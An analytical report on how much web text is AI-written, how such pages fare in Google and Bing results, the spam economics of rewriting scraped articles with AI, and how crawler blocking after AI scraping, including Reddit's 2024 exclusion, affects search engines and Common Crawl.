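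Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. Both used Common Crawl and versions of the same detector. According to its methodology, Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but doing so would raise its figure only to about 13% if the detector missed 28% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text.

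Most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams selected pages and set their detectors. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and their detector flagged old pages in English over four times as often as Pew's did. The true share for English could lie anywhere between the two figures. Both figures include human writing that AI has substantially edited, as well as pages written entirely by AI.

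In all the studies, AI text is least common on well-established sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, Google's link-based score, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most central sites and 27.5% of pages from the least central, which include small businesses and personal sites. They found it on about 6% of American government and university pages. A search engine that favors well-linked sites will therefore show a smaller share of AI text than its index contains, even if it doesn't try to detect such text.

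### AI-written pages in search results

Three studies have looked for AI-written pages in search results. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, by the marketing agency Graphite, checked articles in the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 searches. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) judged whole sites by testing 15 pages from each, which is more reliable than testing one. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) used the detector from Ahrefs, where Law works.

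| | Graphite | He and Govindan | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine and date | Google, June 2025 | Bing, February–August 2025 | Google, June 2026 |
| Sample | Articles in the first two pages of results | Sites in the top 20 for how-to searches | Pages in the top ten |
| Mostly AI-written | 14% | 13.6% | 8.4% in first place, 11.7% in tenth |
| False positives | 4.2% | 0.12% of sites | Not published |
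| False negatives | 0.6% for GPT-4o text | About 2% for older models | Not published |

Correcting for the detector's errors lowers Graphite's 14% to about 10%. The correction is proportionally larger for the top result. The detector flagged 7% of first-place articles as machine-written, but if it wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles, the true share was about 3%.

*AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (The Star, 2026) reports Graphite's estimate that AI has written around half of new articles since January 2025. Only a tenth of the articles in Google's results are AI-written, which suggests that Google ranks much AI writing too low to be seen. The difference exaggerates this effect, though, because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT.

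He and Govindan found little sign of such filtering at Bing. Mostly AI-written sites had a median position of 12 in Bing's results, compared with 11 for other sites. In 44% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results was from a mostly AI-written site. They could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results, because the rest had too few pages with enough suitable text.

These figures may be too low because detectors are less reliable on text from newer models. He and Govindan tested their software on seven sites from each of nine models released in 2026, and it missed every site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector, Pangram, correctly classified all 1,320 pages they gave it, including pages from a newer website builder that their software couldn't detect. But using Pangram on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300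 for their method.

The same weakness makes it hard to tell whether AI writing has leveled off among new articles. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Graphite tested how often its detector missed AI writing by using articles Graphite had generated with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. If publishers have moved to newer models and the detector misses more of their writing, the measured share could level off while the true share keeps rising.

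Google's countermeasures against scrapers have made later studies harder. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites Ahrefs' estimate that 5% to 20% of the results pages it received were altered, depending on the supplier. The problem apparently began in late summer 2026, after Law collected his data.

### Rewriting a scraped article

Suppose a spammer uses a rank tracker to find that the gardening magazine's article on lawn weeds draws many searches. He copies the text and tells a model to reword and reorder it. He may add material from two rival articles. He publishes the result under an invented author's name and repeats the process for thousands of other subjects. Software that detects duplicates by comparing strings of words will find few matches, although his article says nothing that the magazine and its rivals hadn't already said.

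To create test sites for an experiment, He and Govindan had models summarise existing web pages and write new ones from the summaries. They produced pages for 1,172 sites on a budget of $300, or less than 2 cents a page. At $5 per 1,000 page views, a copier would recover that cost within four views.

Some owners publish on this scale. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and together had more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one fictitious author. Another 32 sites carried no advertising but linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings, much like the link farms of the 1990s. He and Govindan didn't trace any of this text to a scraped original, so their study shows that mass production is common but doesn't measure how much of the text was stolen and rewritten.

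Detectors may also miss rewritten articles. When He and Govindan gave models the full text of human-written pages and asked for a polished version, their software labeled at most three of the 328 resulting sites as mostly AI-written in each trial. They intended this, to avoid counting people who use AI to improve their own writing. But a copier who stays close to the original could also go undetected.

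Google's spam policies do not ban AI writing, but they do ban mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, which Google calls scaled content abuse. This includes scraping other people's work and rewording it automatically without adding anything useful. Google can rank offending pages lower or remove them from its results. The policy sensibly covers low-effort copying by people too, but it requires Google to judge a site's purpose and value, which is harder than counting matching words.

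Law reports that marketers have collected examples of sites that published large amounts of AI text, gained traffic quickly and then lost it within months. His averages didn't show this pattern. Pages with mostly AI text appeared in Google's results less often than other pages, but their numbers stayed stable over two periods of several months. Google had indexed 40% of the mostly AI pages in his sample, compared with 49% of pages with little AI text. Law thinks Google is responding to poor quality rather than to AI itself, which fits the small differences between the two groups. Even if Google catches a spam site after a few months, an article that cost 2 cents has probably earned back its cost by then.

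### Reddit's exclusion of search engines

The clearest case of missing pages began around 25 June 2024, when Reddit changed its robots.txt to tell all crawlers to stay out of the whole site. Willison (2024) noticed that a Google testing tool seemed to receive a different version of the file. A month later, 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported that Bing, DuckDuckGo and Mojeek no longer returned full results from Reddit.

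Engadget's *AI search engines that don’t pay up can’t index Reddit content* confirmed that a Bing search for Reddit posts from the previous week found nothing. A DuckDuckGo search by 404 Media returned seven links without descriptions. Older posts could remain in an engine's index, so at first it was mainly recent posts that were missing. The gap grows as people write new posts that the engine can't collect.

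Google had recently signed a licence to train AI models on Reddit's content, reportedly for $60 million a year. That is roughly 0.025% of Google's annual search revenue, but far more than a small search engine could afford. SiliconANGLE's *Reddit blocks Bing, several other search engines from indexing its platform* (2024) reported that the block probably affected Mojeek and Qwant, whose users are mainly in Britain and France.

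Reddit denied giving Google exclusive access. Its spokesman, Tim Rathschmidt, told The Verge, in a statement reposted on downes.ca, that the block was "not at all related" to the Google deal. He said some search engines were "unable or unwilling to make enforceable promises" about how they would use Reddit's content. Reddit told 9to5Google that the block applied to every crawler whose operator would not rule out AI training, and that the Internet Archive still had access.

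Engadget found that Brave's search engine could still show Reddit results, which gives some support to Reddit's account. Google, however, had paid for permission to train AI on Reddit's posts. A search engine apparently had to either promise not to train on the posts or reach an agreement that allowed it. The exclusion was therefore a consequence of AI scraping, even if Reddit never intended to favor Google.

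Bevendorff and colleagues found DuckDuckGo's results extremely similar to Bing's, so a site that blocks Bing probably disappears from DuckDuckGo too. Blocking crawlers can also encourage more scraping, since companies without access to Reddit can take its posts from Google's results, as Reddit later alleged in its lawsuit.

### Common Crawl and small search engines

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found changes similar to Reddit's across the web. It audited AI training collections, all drawn from Common Crawl, and used archived copies of robots.txt to track sites' rules from 2016 to April 2024. Among the largest sites in the collections, the share of news text from sites that completely barred at least one AI-related crawler rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

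The audit counted a site's text as restricted if the site barred any one of several organisations, so its headline figures overstate how much text each crawler was barred from. The table therefore uses the separate rates, alongside those from a later survey of the million most visited websites, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

| Crawler or setting blocked | Share of text on the largest sites in one collection, April 2024 | Share of the top million sites, September 2025 |
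|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training crawler | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Anthropic's training crawler | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Google's AI training setting | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Google's search crawler | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The columns measure different things, so the lower figures in 2025 do not mean that owners relaxed their rules. Large sites count for more in the first column, and they block AI crawlers more often. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* found that 7.3% of the sites it sampled in 2026 blocked Common Crawl. Known Agents' *What is CCBot?* reports that 25% of the top sites it tracked in October 2026 had rules for Common Crawl's crawler, though a rule can also grant access.

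Common Crawl is a web archive, not a search engine. Researchers and small developers use it because they can't afford to crawl the web themselves. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI training can undermine the open web* warns that rules aimed at large AI companies also shut out these users.

A site can also allow a crawler in robots.txt and then refuse its requests, for example because a firewall stops any program it doesn't recognise. *Web crawl refusals* examined this problem in Common Crawl's collection from November and December 2023, using only sites whose robots.txt did not bar Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers found that sites signal refusals in many ways, which makes a refusal hard to tell from an ordinary error.

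Small search engines face the same risk. A firewall that lets Googlebot and Bingbot through by name may block Mojeek's crawler, and Mojeek's staff would then have to contact each site's owner to get access. The evidence is mostly individual complaints rather than good counts of the sites that small engines have lost.

### From AI scraping to poorer search results

AI scraping makes search indexes poorer in this way only if it causes site owners to block crawlers, the blocks remove pages from search indexes, and the missing pages make results worse.

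There is good evidence that AI prompted the blocking. Restrictions rose immediately after OpenAI and Google announced ways to refuse AI training in 2023, while the share of sites blocking Googlebot, Google's search crawler, stayed flat. If owners had become more hostile to crawlers in general, they should have blocked Googlebot more often too. The announcements explain part of the jump, because owners can't block a crawler by name until the company publishes the name. The timing also doesn't show how many owners objected to AI training and how many objected to the load on their servers.

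There is almost no sign that blocks have removed pages from Google's index. Bing and several smaller engines, however, were documented to be missing Reddit posts, at least in 2024, which made their indexes less complete and less current. Nobody has shown how many other sites these engines lost because of AI.

The effect on search results is the weakest part of the argument. A missing page does little harm if the index holds others that are just as good. Suppose a search engine can't reach 10% of sites, chosen at random. If ten sites explain how to clear weeds, the chance that the engine has lost all ten is one in ten billion. If only one site has the answer, the chance of losing it is one in ten. Blocking should therefore do most harm to searches for unusual experiences, local news and original research. Reddit threads often answer such searches, but no before-and-after test has measured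 how much worse Bing's answers became without them.

AI training data offer a partial comparison. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. News sites rated highly for factual accuracy supplied 0.46% of its text in 2020 but only 0.26% in 2025, as they blocked crawlers more often than unreliable sites did. The fall could also have had other causes, since FineWeb includes only part of what Common Crawl collects. The share of FineWeb that a model rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, so by that measure the collection's overall quality didn't fall.

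Researchers have measured the growth of AI-written text and found it in search results, including at the top. They haven't established how much of it copies scraped articles or how often it pushes a better page too far down the results for searchers to notice. Yu and colleagues' experiment showed that answers can be unoriginal and still correct. A searcher who opens five results may find the same correct advice reworded five times.

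### Whether closure helps large search engines

Google stands to benefit most when sites block crawlers. PADAS Lab's *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives* found that robots.txt files favor Googlebot and two of Google's advertising crawlers. Unlike Google, a new search engine can't send sites visitors until it has a good index, and it can't build one if sites block it.

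AI companies that can pay for licences have another advantage. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers and refused those of other AI companies, in line with OpenAI's licence deals. A company that can't pay has to do without the articles or get them indirectly.

A search company's size doesn't guarantee it access to sites. Microsoft could easily have afforded Reddit's reported price, but Bing still lost access, while the much smaller Brave kept it. Site owners also opt out of Google's AI training nearly as often as they block Anthropic's crawler, so Google's popularity in search gives it only a small advantage in collecting training data. Its advantage is larger in AI search, because Googlebot, its search crawler, also collects the pages for AI Overviews. Sites block other companies' AI search crawlers more often than Googlebot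 but less often than training crawlers. Zyte found that about twice as many sites blocked OpenAI's search crawler as expressly allowed it.

Closure probably protects Google's lead in coverage, but it is less clear whether it has also won Google more users. Google dominated web search long before sites began blocking AI crawlers, and people who stayed with it after 2024 may never have noticed that Reddit was missing from Bing.
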